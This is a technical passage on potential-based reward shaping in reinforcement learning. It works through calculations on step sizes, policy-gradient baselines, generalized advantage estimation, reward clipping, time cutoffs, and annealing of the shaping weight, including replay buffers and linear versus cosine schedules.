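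With a step size of 1/(n + 1), the same reduction takes about 15 billion visits. This is a general problem. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that with step sizes of 1/t at time t, the time to converge can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), and gave a simple example in which it does. With step sizes of 1/t^ω, where ω is between 1/2 and 1, the growth is only polynomial. In the self-looping state, a step size of 1/(n + 1)^0.8 reduces the number of visits from about 15 billion to about 5,900.

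*Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) restates their bound for this slower decay. Apart from constants and minor logarithmic factors, the number of steps sufficient to bring the error below ε (here a target accuracy, not the exploration rate) is

[r_max² / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)]^(1/ω) + [(1/(1 − γ)) × log(r_max / ((1 − γ)ε))]^(1/(1 − ω)),

where r_max is the largest possible reward. The left-hand term is the cost of averaging out randomness. The right-hand term has the same form as the count for the self-looping state, and reflects the time needed for the starting error to fade. Inside its logarithm, r_max/(1 − γ) is the largest possible return, and so the largest error that a learner starting from zero can have. If βΦ is larger still, it should take over that place in the logarithm. The cost would then grow with a power of log β, which is much slower than β itself, though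 with ω = 0.8 the power is 5.

Another remedy keeps the 1/n decay but makes the steps larger. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) gives conditions under which the mean squared error with steps of 1/n falls no faster than 1/n^(2(1−γ)), which is 1/n^0.2 at γ = 0.9. Dividing the step size by 1 − γ avoids this slow rate. In the self-looping state, steps of 10/(n + 1) cut the error to a tenth in nine visits. But the first step is then 5, so with random rewards the early estimates could far overshoot their targets.

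None of these step sizes helps with a state that the agent rarely visits, such as x, which 95% of episodes never reached. The step size only determines how much the agent learns from each visit.

### Why neural networks break the exact match

In a table, an update after visiting one state changes only that state's estimates. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared weights, so the update also changes the estimates for other states, including states the agent has never seen. These updates can overwrite a state's starting guess before the agent has any data about that state.

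Rashid and colleagues demonstrated this with a small curve-fitting task. They set the final layer of ten networks so that every output started near 3, then trained the networks on a handful of points. Away from those points, the outputs did not reliably stay near 3 and varied widely between networks. The researchers concluded that a high starting value is easy to set in a network but doesn't last long enough to guide exploration. They also noted that common initialisations give values near zero. If all the task's rewards are zero or positive, zero is the lowest possible value, so these learners start out underestimating almost every value.

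Sharing weights between states can help or harm learning. Suppose two states, y₁ and y₂, share a single weight, so their value estimates are always equal, and both estimates start at 10. If y₁ is worth 0.2, then 24 visits to y₁ with a step size of 0.1 bring both estimates down to 0.98. This corrects most of the error for y₂ without a visit if y₂ is also worth 0.2, but leaves its estimate far too low if it is worth 10.

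A network may also be unable to represent the potential. In the same example, no setting of the shared weight can start y₁ at 10 and y₂ at 0. Shaping rewards can still include that difference, because the program computes them outside the network. Wiewiora expected that shaping might keep an advantage over starting values in such cases, but left the analysis to future work. Müller and Kudenko likewise consider it difficult and often undesirable to adjust the initial values directly in deep reinforcement learning.

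The equivalence still holds if the program adds βΦ(s) to the network's output as a fixed quantity and trains only the network. The error on each move is then the same as with shaping rewards, by the same algebra as before. The fixed quantity doesn't depend on the weights, so the weight updates are the same too. The equivalence fails when the program instead tries to put the potential into the network's starting weights.

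In either case, the visit counts from the table no longer apply, and the starting error is no longer guaranteed to disappear eventually. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) analysed the simpler case, in which each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that the weights converge to a bounded set, which rules out unlimited growth but doesn't guarantee that the estimates reach the optimal values.

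## Calculations for policy-gradient methods: when shaping cancels and when it does not

A Q-learner needs data to correct a wrong potential, but in a policy-gradient method that uses complete returns, the potential cancels out of the average update from the first episode. The potential still changes the noise in the updates, and in methods that rely on a critic, an inaccurate critic leaves part of the potential in the average update.

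### With complete returns, the potential is a baseline

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method, and a chip-placement experiment described later uses it. It waits until the episode ends. For each action a_t that the agent took in a state s_t, it then changes the policy's parameters in proportion to G_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), where G_t is the discounted return from step t onwards. If the terminal potential is zero, the shaping terms after step t cancel as they do in the invariance proof, and the shaped return is

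G_t − βΦ(s_t).

The agent is already in s_t when it chooses its action, so shaping subtracts βΦ(s_t) whichever action it chooses. This amount is a baseline, so it does not change the average update. The average of ∇ log π(a | s_t) over the policy's own actions is the sum of π × (∇π / π), which is the sum of ∇π. That sum is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1, and multiplying it by βΦ(s_t) still gives 0.

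*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any potential with a constant terminal value. The proof covers the common form of the update, which omits one discount factor and is not strictly the gradient of any objective. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives the same identity without discounting, for a shaped reward equal to each action's log-probability under a policy trained on demonstrations.

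The same is not true of the noise. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between x, worth 1, and y, worth 0.2, and currently picks each half the time. The policy has one parameter, and raising it makes x more likely. The table gives the change in that parameter after one episode, before multiplying by the step size.

| βΦ(s) | Change after trying x | Change after trying y | Average | Standard deviation |
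|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9.4 | +5.2 | −4.8 | +0.2 | 5.0 |
| 0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 10.6 | −4.8 | +5.2 | +0.2 | 5.0 |

A well-chosen potential removes the noise entirely here, but a badly scaled one can make it many times larger. Gupta and colleagues showed that in a one-step task, a positive potential always adds noise if it exceeds twice the reward of every action. They point out that this can happen even when the potential is the optimal value function, because the agent's returns early in training may be far below optimal.

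### How noise can decide the outcome

The top and bottom rows of the table have the same average and standard deviation, but the low baseline makes whichever action the agent tries more likely, while the high baseline makes it less likely.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this difference can determine what the agent ends up learning. They mostly studied natural policy gradient, a variant that, for the policies they used, divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. In one test, the agent chose repeatedly between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, with a baseline of −1. Over 100 runs of 200 steps each, 5%, 14% or 22% of the runs settled on the option worth 0, depending on the step size, with the largest step size giving 22%.

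The failures come from a feedback loop. With a step size of 0.5 and a policy that starts at even odds, an agent that picks the worthless option receives 0 − (−1) = 1, and the probability of the good option falls from 0.50 to 0.27. A second and a third unlucky pick lower it to 0.16 and then 0.09. The chance of three in a row is about 31%. The agent can still recover if it samples the good option, but each unlucky pick makes that less likely. Chung and colleagues proved that with any fixed negative baseline, the agent has a positive probability of never picking the good option.

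Reducing the noise does not always prevent this. The next test had three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy began with a strong preference for the worst. Some runs with the baseline that minimises the noise ended up on the option worth 0.7. The noise was equally large with baselines 0.5 higher and 0.5 lower, but all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, while some with the lower one did not. The minimum-noise baseline can lie below 0.7, and then trying the second-best option makes the agent more likely to choose it again. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 makes the best option more likely whichever option the agent tries.

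Shaping subtracts βΦ(s) from the return, so a negative potential should act as a low baseline, though Chung and colleagues do not discuss potentials. Designers often use minus the distance to the goal as the potential, which is −3 at A in the corridor. At β = 1, an agent that bumps into the wall and then walks to G gets a shaped return of 0.729 + 3 = 3.729, so the update makes the bump more likely. The same potential trapped the greedy Q-learner. Adding 4 to every non-terminal potential raises the value at A to 1. The same walk then has a shaped return of −0.271, so the update makes the bump less likely. The theorem applies equally to both potentials.

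The proofs concern single-state problems, but Chung and colleagues saw the same pattern on a 10 × 10 grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. They gave the agent exact action values, so the noise in the updates came only from which states and actions it sampled. When the baseline was 1 below the value that minimises this noise, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to better returns and more varied behaviour, though the agent didn't fully converge to the best policy.

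Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient converges in the single-state case with any bounded baseline if the agent keeps sampling every action often enough and reweights the updates to compensate. The ordinary policy gradient also converges eventually in the two-option test, but they found that it could stay near the wrong option for a long time with a negative baseline.

Another remedy is to subtract the policy's own current value as a baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient then reaches the optimal policy with probability 1, given suitable step sizes. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, which stops the best action's probability from shrinking to zero. It doesn't work by reducing the variance of the updates, which is unbounded with or without it. Under shaping, subtracting V(s) − βΦ(s)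 removes the potential completely, but in practice a critic has to learn that value first.

### What the parameter λ lets through

Many policy-gradient programs use generalized advantage estimation, a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It blends the one-step estimate of an advantage with the estimate from the complete return. The one-step estimate is δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where V is the critic, and the blend is

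δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ ranges from 0, where only the one-step estimate remains, to 1, where the critic's intermediate values cancel and leave the complete return minus V(s_t). Schulman and colleagues showed that with λ = 1 the update is correct on average even if the critic is inaccurate, but very noisy. A lower λ reduces the noise but introduces a systematic error if the critic is inaccurate.

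Now suppose the critic is still zero everywhere, as it roughly is at the start of training. The contribution of shaping to the estimate is then the sum of (γλ)^l × β[γΦ(s_{t+l+1}) − Φ(s_{t+l})] over l = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each later state appears twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves. Collecting the two terms for each state gives

β[(1 − λ) Σ_{l≥1} γ^l λ^(l−1) Φ(s_{t+l}) − Φ(s_t)].

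Schulman and colleagues do not state this formula, but it follows from their definition. Shaping adds a state's potential to the reward when the agent arrives and subtracts it one step later, when it counts only λ times as much. A fraction 1 − λ of the potential therefore remains.

At λ = 1, only the baseline −βΦ(s_t) remains. At λ = 0, the expression reduces to β[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)], so the learner evaluates each action by its immediate task reward and how much it raises the potential.

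The corridor with the side room D shows the effect. From B, the agent can walk directly to G through C, or it can enter D, come back and then walk to G. The table gives the estimated advantage of the first move on the direct route minus that of the first move on the detour, with γ = 0.9 and a critic that always outputs zero. A negative number means entering D looks better.

| λ | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
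|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.14 | −1.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.18 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A moderate λ is enough to correct the mistake at β = 1, but at β = 10 the learner prefers D even at λ = 0.95. The error is largest in the row for λ = 0.5 because the detour passes through B and C again and collects part of their potentials too.

Even at λ = 0.95, the shaping terms that don't cancel add up when the agent stays in an overrated region. If γ = 0.99 and the region has the same potential Φ throughout, then entering it, compared with moving to a state of zero potential, adds about 5% of βΦ to the estimate when the agent leaves after one step, 38% when it stays for 10 steps, and 79% when it stays for 50. At λ = 1, the added amount would be zero in every case.

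Climbing the potential one step at a time is the right behaviour if the potential is good enough. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, proved that if Φ equals the optimal value function, the expected shaped reward is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. In the corridor, the optimal values are 0.9 at B, 1 at C and 0.81 at D. Stepping from B to C earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, while stepping from B to D earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, which equals the return lost by taking the detour. The agent can therefore detect the mistake from its next reward. But a designer who had this potential would already have nearly solved the task, and Zou and colleagues only try to approximate it by learning from similar tasks.

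### The critic's error takes the place of the potential

A critic that starts at zero soon begins to learn. Rearranging the one-step estimate shows what happens to the potential as it does:

r + β[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γV(s′) − V(s) = r + γ[V(s′) + βΦ(s′)] − [V(s) + βΦ(s)].

A shaped learner with critic V therefore gets the same advantage estimates as an unshaped learner with critic V + βΦ, at any λ. This resembles Wiewiora's result for Q-learning. While V is zero, the equivalent unshaped learner's critic is βΦ.

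The exact critic for the shaped reward is the policy's true task value minus βΦ. Adding βΦ recovers the true task value, so the estimates match those of an unshaped learner with an exact critic. Shaping therefore cancels for every λ and in every sample, not just on average.

If the critic is inaccurate, write e(s) for the difference between V(s) + βΦ(s) and the policy's true task value. By the same algebra as before, the error in the advantage estimate is

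(1 − λ) Σ_{l≥1} γ^l λ^(l−1) e(s_{t+l}) − e(s_t).

This is the earlier formula with e in place of βΦ, so the average update depends on the accuracy of the value estimates when λ is below 1, although policy invariance does not.

The formula also shows how shaping can help. In the original corridor, the agent that chooses by coin toss has true values of about 0.43 at A, 0.52 at B and 0.74 at C. Without shaping, a critic that starts at zero is too low by these amounts. With the designer's potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at β = 1, the initial errors shrink to −0.23, −0.02 and 0.06. At β = 10 they are about 1.6, 4.5 and 7.3, far worse than with no shaping.

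A large weight also requires a more precise critic. Suppose that at β = 10 the critic has learned the task values exactly but only 90% of the shift −βΦ. The remaining error is Φ, the same as at β = 1 with a critic that has learned none of the shift. But the shift doesn't depend on the policy, so while β is fixed the critic has to learn it only once, even though the task values keep changing as the policy improves.

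These results qualify the claim by Hounwanou and colleagues that a poor potential can only slow learning. Their design uses generalized advantage estimation and proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy-gradient method, but they leave convergence to later work. When λ is below 1 and the critic is still wrong, the average update can favour the overrated states, so more data can temporarily move the policy in the wrong direction.

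Besides the critic, the type of network and the method of exploration can keep an agent from reaching the optimal policy in a reasonable time, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), which trains a humanoid robot to run.

### When shaping noise drowns out the task

Practitioners sometimes say that a large shaping reward "dominates" the task reward. With complete returns and a zero terminal potential, this is a problem of scale, and shaping does not pull the average update towards states with high potential.

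Many programs normalise advantages before each update by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation, so that the size of the update doesn't depend on the units of the reward. Suppose the task part of the advantages has a standard deviation of 1, the shaping part has a standard deviation of 10, and the two are uncorrelated. Their variances add to 101, so the total standard deviation is about 10.05. Dividing by this reduces the task part, and its contribution to the update, to about a tenth of its former size.

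The noise also makes the direction of the update less reliable. Averaging over N samples reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √N, so if the noise in the update grows in proportion to the spread of the advantages, the learner needs about 100 times as many samples to estimate the direction equally well. If the shaping part had a standard deviation of 1 instead, the task part would keep 71% of its size and the learner would need only twice as many samples.

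Normalising shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't cause this second problem. Multiplying the step size by ten would restore the task part to its old size, but it would also restore the noise. A better critic helps because it removes the shaping part before the division. Reducing β also helps, since the standard deviation of the shaping part is proportional to β.

These figures are calculated from assumed standard deviations, not measured. In practice, the shaping part may be correlated with the task part, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

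### Clipped rewards and interrupted episodes

Bahrpeyma lists bootstrapped critics and reward normalisation among the places where theory and practice often diverge. Some common ways of processing rewards change which policy is optimal, rather than only adding noise or bias.

Reward clipping can stop shaping from cancelling. It replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1, usually to keep the updates stable. Suppose four states with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3 form a loop, and there is no discounting. At β = 1, one lap earns shaping rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −3, which add up to zero. After clipping, the last reward is −1, so each lap earns 2. An agent that loops forever now earns more than any agent that finishes the task, and more data and a better critic would only make the agent more likely to learn to loop.

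The fix is to clip the task reward first and add the shaping term afterwards. The shaping terms then cancel again, although clipping may still change the task. Dividing all rewards by one fixed number is harmless, because it only rescales the task reward and the potential together. If the divisor changes during an episode, the cancellation fails. For example, if the shaping terms are +10 on entering a state and −10 on leaving it, and the divisor rises from 1 to 2 in between, the scaled terms sum to 5 instead of 0.

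Time limits cause a similar problem. An episode may stop after a fixed number of steps because the task really ends then, or only to restart a task that could have continued. In the second case, the learner usually adds the critic's estimate for the last state in place of the rewards that would have followed. The potential has to be handled the same way, so it should be zero if the task really ended and keep its usual value for the last state if the episode was only cut off.

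For example, suppose the agent is at B with one step left before the cutoff, and β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The table gives the estimated return for each of its two options. The exact critic is computed for an agent that takes the shortest path to G.

| Potential of the last state | Critic's estimate for the last state | Enter D | Step to C | Lead of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Left out | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
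| Kept | Left out | 0.31 | 0.22 | −0.09 |
| Kept | Added, exact | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Set to zero | Added, exact | −0.58 | −0.32 | 0.26 |

If the task really ends at the cutoff, the top row is right, because neither move earns any task reward. Grześ's rule of zero potential covers this case. If the task continues, the third row is right and gives the true lead of 0.17. The second row rewards the agent for being in a state with high potential when time runs out, and no later shaping term cancels that reward. The bottom row penalises the agent for being in such a state, because it subtracts the last state's potential a second time after an exact critic for the shaped reward has already subtracted it. Here the penalty happens to favour C because the designer overrated D, but with an accurate potential it would push the agent away from promising states.

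Adding the critic's estimate at a cutoff also weakens the guarantee at λ = 1, which assumes that the learner sees the complete return. If the critic is still zero, shaping adds γ^k βΦ(s′) to the advantage estimate for a segment of k steps that ends in state s′. With γ = 0.99 and k = 100, this is 37% of βΦ(s′). An agent trained on short segments can therefore be drawn towards high-potential states even at λ = 1, until the critic has learned to subtract the potential.

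## Calculations for a shaping weight that changes during training

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, so it doesn't directly cover annealing. A later theorem does, if the program computes each shaping reward with two weights, one for the state the agent leaves and one for the state it enters. Most code uses a single weight, but the error is very small when the weight β falls slowly. The learner's value estimates are a bigger problem, because they still contain the offset −βΦ(s) from earlier, larger weights.

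### A potential that depends on time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential of a state change from one time step to the next. If the agent leaves s at step k and arrives in s′ at step k + 1, the shaping reward uses the potential of s at step k and the potential of s′ at step k + 1. With annealing, the potential at step k is β_kΦ(s), so the shaping reward is

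γβ_{k+1}Φ(s′) − β_kΦ(s).

When the agent leaves s′ on the next move, the shaping reward subtracts β_{k+1}Φ(s′), which cancels what it added on arrival. If the terminal potential is zero, shaping therefore changes the return of the whole trajectory by −β₀Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent takes and however β changes. At step k, the value of every action in state s shifts by the same amount, −β_kΦ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

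An agent can converge even if its potential never does, although some researchers had believed otherwise. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with tabular Q-learning in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. On every step, the program gave the state just entered a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the potential ranged from 0 to the state's distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route in both versions. They took longer than unshaped agents, which the theorem allows.

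Bahrpeyma points out that the guarantee applies to a process whose state includes everything the potential depends on. For a preset schedule, this means adding only the time step to the state. An adaptive weight may also depend on the learner's recent scores or value estimates, and he warns against claiming invariance in the original task from this theorem alone. If the program changes an adaptive weight only between episodes, the potential is fixed within each episode, and the 1999 theorem applies to that episode.

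### The extra reward from using one weight

The usual code multiplies the ordinary shaping term by the current weight, which gives β_k[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]. Subtracting Devlin and Kudenko's version leaves

γ(β_k − β_{k+1})Φ(s′).

While β is falling, this is a small extra reward for entering a state with positive potential. An exaggerated schedule that lowers β by 0.1 on every move makes the extra reward visible in the corridor.

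| Move | β before and after | Two weights | One weight | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1.0, 0.9 | 0.205 | 0.250 | 0.045 |
| B to C | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.126 | 0.198 | 0.072 |
| C to G | 0.8, 0.7 | −0.640 | −0.640 | 0 |
| Discounted total | | −0.200 | −0.090 | 0.110 |

With two weights, the shaping rewards sum to −Φ(A), as they did when β stayed at 1. With one weight, the sum is higher by 0.110 on the direct route and by 0.207 on the route through side room D. The increase is larger through D because the agent passes through more states with positive potential while β is falling. This reduces the direct route's lead from 0.154 to 0.057.

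If β only decreases, the extra reward in an episode is at most the fall in β during that episode times the largest absolute potential. If β falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a million steps, it falls by 0.001 in an episode of 1,000 steps, so the extra reward is at most 0.001 times the largest absolute potential. This could change which policy is best only if two policies were almost equally good or the potentials were enormous.

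A program can remove the extra reward by changing β only between episodes, because all the shaping terms in an episode then have the same weight and cancel as usual. A task that never ends isn't divided into episodes, so it needs the two-weight version.

Bahrpeyma states that multiplying a fixed shaping term by a changing weight does not preserve invariance, and that none of the scheduled methods in his comparison uses the correct pairing. He is right about the theorem, but when the weight changes slowly, the violation is too small to explain a badly trained agent.

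### What a reduction does to a Q-table

Wiewiora's equivalence shows what annealing does to a tabular Q-learner. At a fixed weight, a shaped learner behaves like a plain learner whose estimates are higher by βΦ(s). If the program lowers β by Δ between two episodes and leaves the shaped table unchanged, the matching plain estimates all fall by ΔΦ(s), including those that the agent had already corrected from experience.

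The earlier example had a state y worth 0.2, a potential of 10 and a step size of 0.1. The next table gives the plain estimate for y if β drops from 1 to 0 in a single step.

| Visits to y before the drop | Plain estimate before | Plain estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | −6.4 |
| 24 | 0.98 | −9.0 |

If the agent has never visited y, the drop removes the bad guess, as practitioners hope. After 24 visits, the agent has nearly corrected the guess, and the drop replaces a small overestimate with a large underestimate. This does no harm here because x is the better choice anyway. But if y really is worth 10, as the designer thought, and the agent has learned this, the drop lowers its estimate to 0 and the agent leaves y for x, which is worth only 1.

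Devlin and Kudenko proved that no set of starting values can reproduce this. They considered resetting the table at every change, but this would discard what the agent had learned. A program could instead add ΔΦ(s) to every shaped estimate whenever it lowers β by Δ. The shaped estimates would then always match the current weight, but lowering β would not change the plain estimates, so the learner would make the same choices as if β had stayed at its starting value.

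For a tabular Q-learner whose shaping weight changes between episodes, annealing therefore affects behaviour only through estimates that do not yet reflect the new weight. It may help by lowering an estimate that was too high, or do harm by lowering one that was right.

### A better action left behind

Suppose that in a state with potential 2, the agent chooses between actions A and B, both of which end the episode. A is worth 1.0 in task reward, but the learner overestimates it at 1.3 after some lucky rewards. B is worth 1.2, and the learner estimates it correctly. At β = 1, the shaped estimates are −0.7 for A and −0.8 for B, so the learner chooses A.

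If β is still 1, the learner's estimate for A falls to −1.0 as it keeps choosing A. The estimate for B, −0.8, is then higher, so the learner switches to B, the better action, without having to try it again first.

If β has meanwhile fallen to 0.8, the correct shaped value of A is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the learner moves its estimate for A to this value. Its estimate for B is still −0.8 because it has not tried B since β was 1, but B's correct shaped value is now −0.4. The learner therefore stays with A, although it would have switched if the weight had not changed.

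Using two weights in the shaping term wouldn't help. Either action ends the episode, so the term subtracts β times 2 whether it uses one weight or two. The mistake comes from comparing estimates made at different weights.

If β goes on falling to 0 and the agent still doesn't try B, the estimate for A rises to 1.0 while the estimate for B stays at −0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the agent must then try B 22 times before B's estimate exceeds A's. With ε = 0.1, the agent tries B in 5% of episodes, so this takes about 440 episodes.

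As the shaping weight falls, old estimates become too low where the potential is positive and too high where it is negative. With a potential of −2, the estimate for B would be 3.2 at β = 1. At β = 0.8, the learner would correct A to 2.6 and switch to B, whose correct value is 2.8. Because overestimates are easier to correct, a negative potential is safer when the weight falls, whereas the usual advice about starting values favors a positive one.

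### How far an estimate falls behind

The size of this error depends on how often the agent tries each action. Suppose β falls by d between one try and the next. Each fall adds dΦ(s) to the gap between the estimate and its correct value, and each try closes a fraction α of the gap. Just before a try, the gap therefore settles at

dΦ(s) / α.

In the example with A and B, suppose β falls linearly over N episodes, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. While the learner favours A, it tries B in 5% of episodes, so d is 20/N for B and the gap is 400/N. The gap for A is only about 21/N. B is truly better by 0.2, but it keeps looking worse than A if its gap exceeds A's by more than 0.2, which happens when N is below about 1,900. The same schedule would do little harm over 10,000 episodes.

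Annealing therefore works less well with a small data budget. If the schedule covers the same fraction of a shorter run, β changes more between tries of an action, and the estimates for rarely tried actions lag further behind the current β. A larger step size would reduce this lag but make the estimates noisier when rewards are random.

Many deep reinforcement learning programs add another delay by computing bootstrapped targets from an older copy of the critic, called a target network, to keep the targets steady. If the program refreshes the copy every 10,000 steps while β falls to zero over a million, the copy can be out of date by a further 0.01Φ(s) just before the next refresh. This error is usually small, but it is larger when the schedule is short or the potential is large.

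### The reverse pull in policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods that use complete returns avoid this problem if β changes only between episodes. Shaping then acts only as a baseline, so lowering β changes the noise in the updates but not their average.

With a bootstrapping critic, a sudden drop in β temporarily turns the shaping around. Suppose the critic has learned the shaped values exactly, and then β falls by Δ. By the formula for an inaccurate critic, a one-step advantage estimate is now wrong by

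−Δ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)].

This is the shaping term with its sign reversed. Until the critic adjusts to the new weight, the learner undervalues moves to more promising states.

In the corridor, a critic that is exact for the policy "always right" at β = 1 has values of 0.61 at A, 0.4 at B and 0.2 at C. If β drops to 0, the estimated advantage at B is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.22 for stepping right and 0.9 × 0.61 − 0.4 = 0.15 for stepping left. The true advantages are 0 and −0.17. The next updates would therefore train the agent to walk away from the goal, although it already had the best policy and the reward is now the true one.

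A smaller drop in β, from 1 to 0.9, doesn't reverse the order, since the estimates are −0.02 for right and −0.14 for left. The order reverses only if β drops by more than about 0.32 before the critic starts to adjust.

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, raise the same concern about robots trained on several reward terms. Their method trains on the task first and then phases in terms for smooth or efficient movement, so the weight rises instead of falling. These terms are not potential-based. They expected an abrupt change to shift the Q-values by a large amount and destabilise the policy, and a very long transition to waste computation.

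### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Off-policy methods can learn from moves that an earlier version of the policy made. They usually keep these moves in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If the program stores only the total reward for each move, the buffer contains shaping rewards computed with many different weights.

If the shaping weight β falls linearly from 1 to 0 over T steps and a full buffer holds the last N moves, the average stored weight is N/(2T) higher than the current weight. At the end of a million-step schedule, the average is 0.05 for a buffer of 100,000 moves and 0.5 for a buffer of a million, although β has reached zero. The learner continues to train on shaped rewards until new moves have replaced the old ones.

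If every action had the same mix of old and new rewards, the learner would effectively be training at a slightly higher weight, and the ranking of actions would not change. But an action that the agent has stopped trying has only old rewards. In the example with A and B, each stored try of B at β = 1 has a total reward of 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. Replaying these tries, however often the learner does it, leaves its estimate of B outdated.

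The remedy is to store the task reward and the two potentials separately and compute the shaped reward at the current weight each time the learner samples the move. At β = 0.8, a stored try of B gives 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4. The learner can learn that B is better than A without trying B again. Freitag and colleagues likewise store their robots' task and behaviour rewards separately and combine them at the current weight.

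The program should apply the new weight to both potentials. For a move from B to D in the corridor, stored at β = 1, the shaping reward should fall from 0.31 to 0.155 when β reaches 0.5. If the program updates only the weight on D's potential, the result is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.095. The error is −0.5Φ(B), and for other moves it depends on how long ago the program stored them. Two actions in the same state could then have different errors just because the agent tried them at different times.

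In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) apply recomputation to a potential that itself changes. A vision language model compares pairs of images from the task, and the program learns a potential from the model's preferences. After every update of the potential, the program recomputes the shaping rewards in the buffer. Müller and Kudenko claim policy invariance, citing Devlin and Kudenko's theorem. Bahrpeyma leaves that claim unverified because the description doesn't make clear whether both terms are recomputed. He adds that even if they are, the learner faces a sequence of fixed-potential problems, whereas the theorem concerns a single process that changes over time.

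This distinction has limited importance for annealing, because changing the shaping weight produces a sequence of problems that all have the same optimal policies as the task. There is still no proof of how well a neural network learns while the problem keeps changing.

Bahrpeyma separates three goals that discussions of replay often conflate: using correctly paired potentials, keeping an accurate record of the original rewards, and giving the critic a steady target. Storing the original potentials achieves the first two, but a random sample then mixes many weights. Recomputing gives every sampled move the same weight, but the target shifts again when β next changes. Emptying the buffer at each change avoids the mixture but discards data. He found no controlled study that shows which of these drawbacks matters most in practice.

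When training data is scarce, recomputing looks like the best choice for annealing. It keeps all the data and takes one multiplication per move, since only the weight has changed. It should also reduce the difference between annealing and a fixed weight by keeping the estimates up to date, as it would in the tabular case.

### Linear and cosine schedules

A linear schedule that runs from β_init to zero over T steps sets the weight at step t to

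β(t) = β_init(1 − t/T).

For the cosine schedule, Yang (2026), in *PhysEDA*, a chip-design paper, uses the common form with a lowest value, or floor, of β_min:

β(t) = β_min + (β_init − β_min) × [1 + cos(πt/T)] / 2.

The next table compares the two for a start of 1 and a floor of 0. The last two columns give the fraction of its original size that the task part of the advantages keeps after the program normalises them. As before, the shaping part has ten times the standard deviation of the task part at β = 1.

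| Training completed | Linear weight | Cosine weight | Task part kept, linear | Task part kept, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 13% | 12% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 37% | 56% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 71% | 97% |

Both schedules have an average weight of 0.5 over the whole run, but the cosine schedule gives more shaping in the first half and less in the second. Over the last quarter, its average weight is 0.05, compared with 0.125 for the linear schedule. If shaping noise is obscuring the task reward, the cosine schedule leaves more training time in which the task reward dominates. Its lower weight late in training is a disadvantage if the agent still needs guidance then, for instance because it has only just reached the difficult part of the task.

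Yang prefers the cosine schedule because it keeps the weight roughly constant over the first quarter of training and avoids an "abrupt cutoff" near the end. The first reason is only approximately true, since the weight has fallen by 15% by the end of that quarter. The second needs qualifying because a linear schedule also reaches zero without a jump, and only its slope changes abruptly.

That rate does affect the critic. The cosine schedule is steepest halfway through, where it falls 1.57 times as fast as the linear one, and is almost flat at the end. Suppose training lasts 10,000 episodes, the agent visits a state in 1% of them, and the step size is 0.1. With the linear schedule, the estimate for that state is still 0.10Φ(s) too low when training stops. With the cosine schedule, the shortfall peaks at 0.15Φ(s) and shrinks to 0.04Φ(s) by the end.

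A linear schedule can achieve the same result by finishing early. If β reaches zero after 90% of training and stays there, the agent visits the state ten more times at a fixed weight, and the gap again shrinks to about 0.04Φ(s). At least in this calculation, the time left for the critic to adjust matters more than the exact curve. Experiments that compare schedules need to control for this time. Otherwise, researchers may attribute a benefit to the cosine shape when it comes from β changing little late in training.

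### A floor above zero

Some schedules stop at a small positive weight. With correct potential-based shaping and a zero terminal potential, a final weight of 0.1 doesn't change which policies are optimal. It shifts the correct values by −0.1Φ(s), so anyone who uses the critic to predict task reward has to add 0.1Φ(s) back. It also leaves a tenth of the shaping noise. In the case shown in the last table, the task part would never keep more than 71% of its size.

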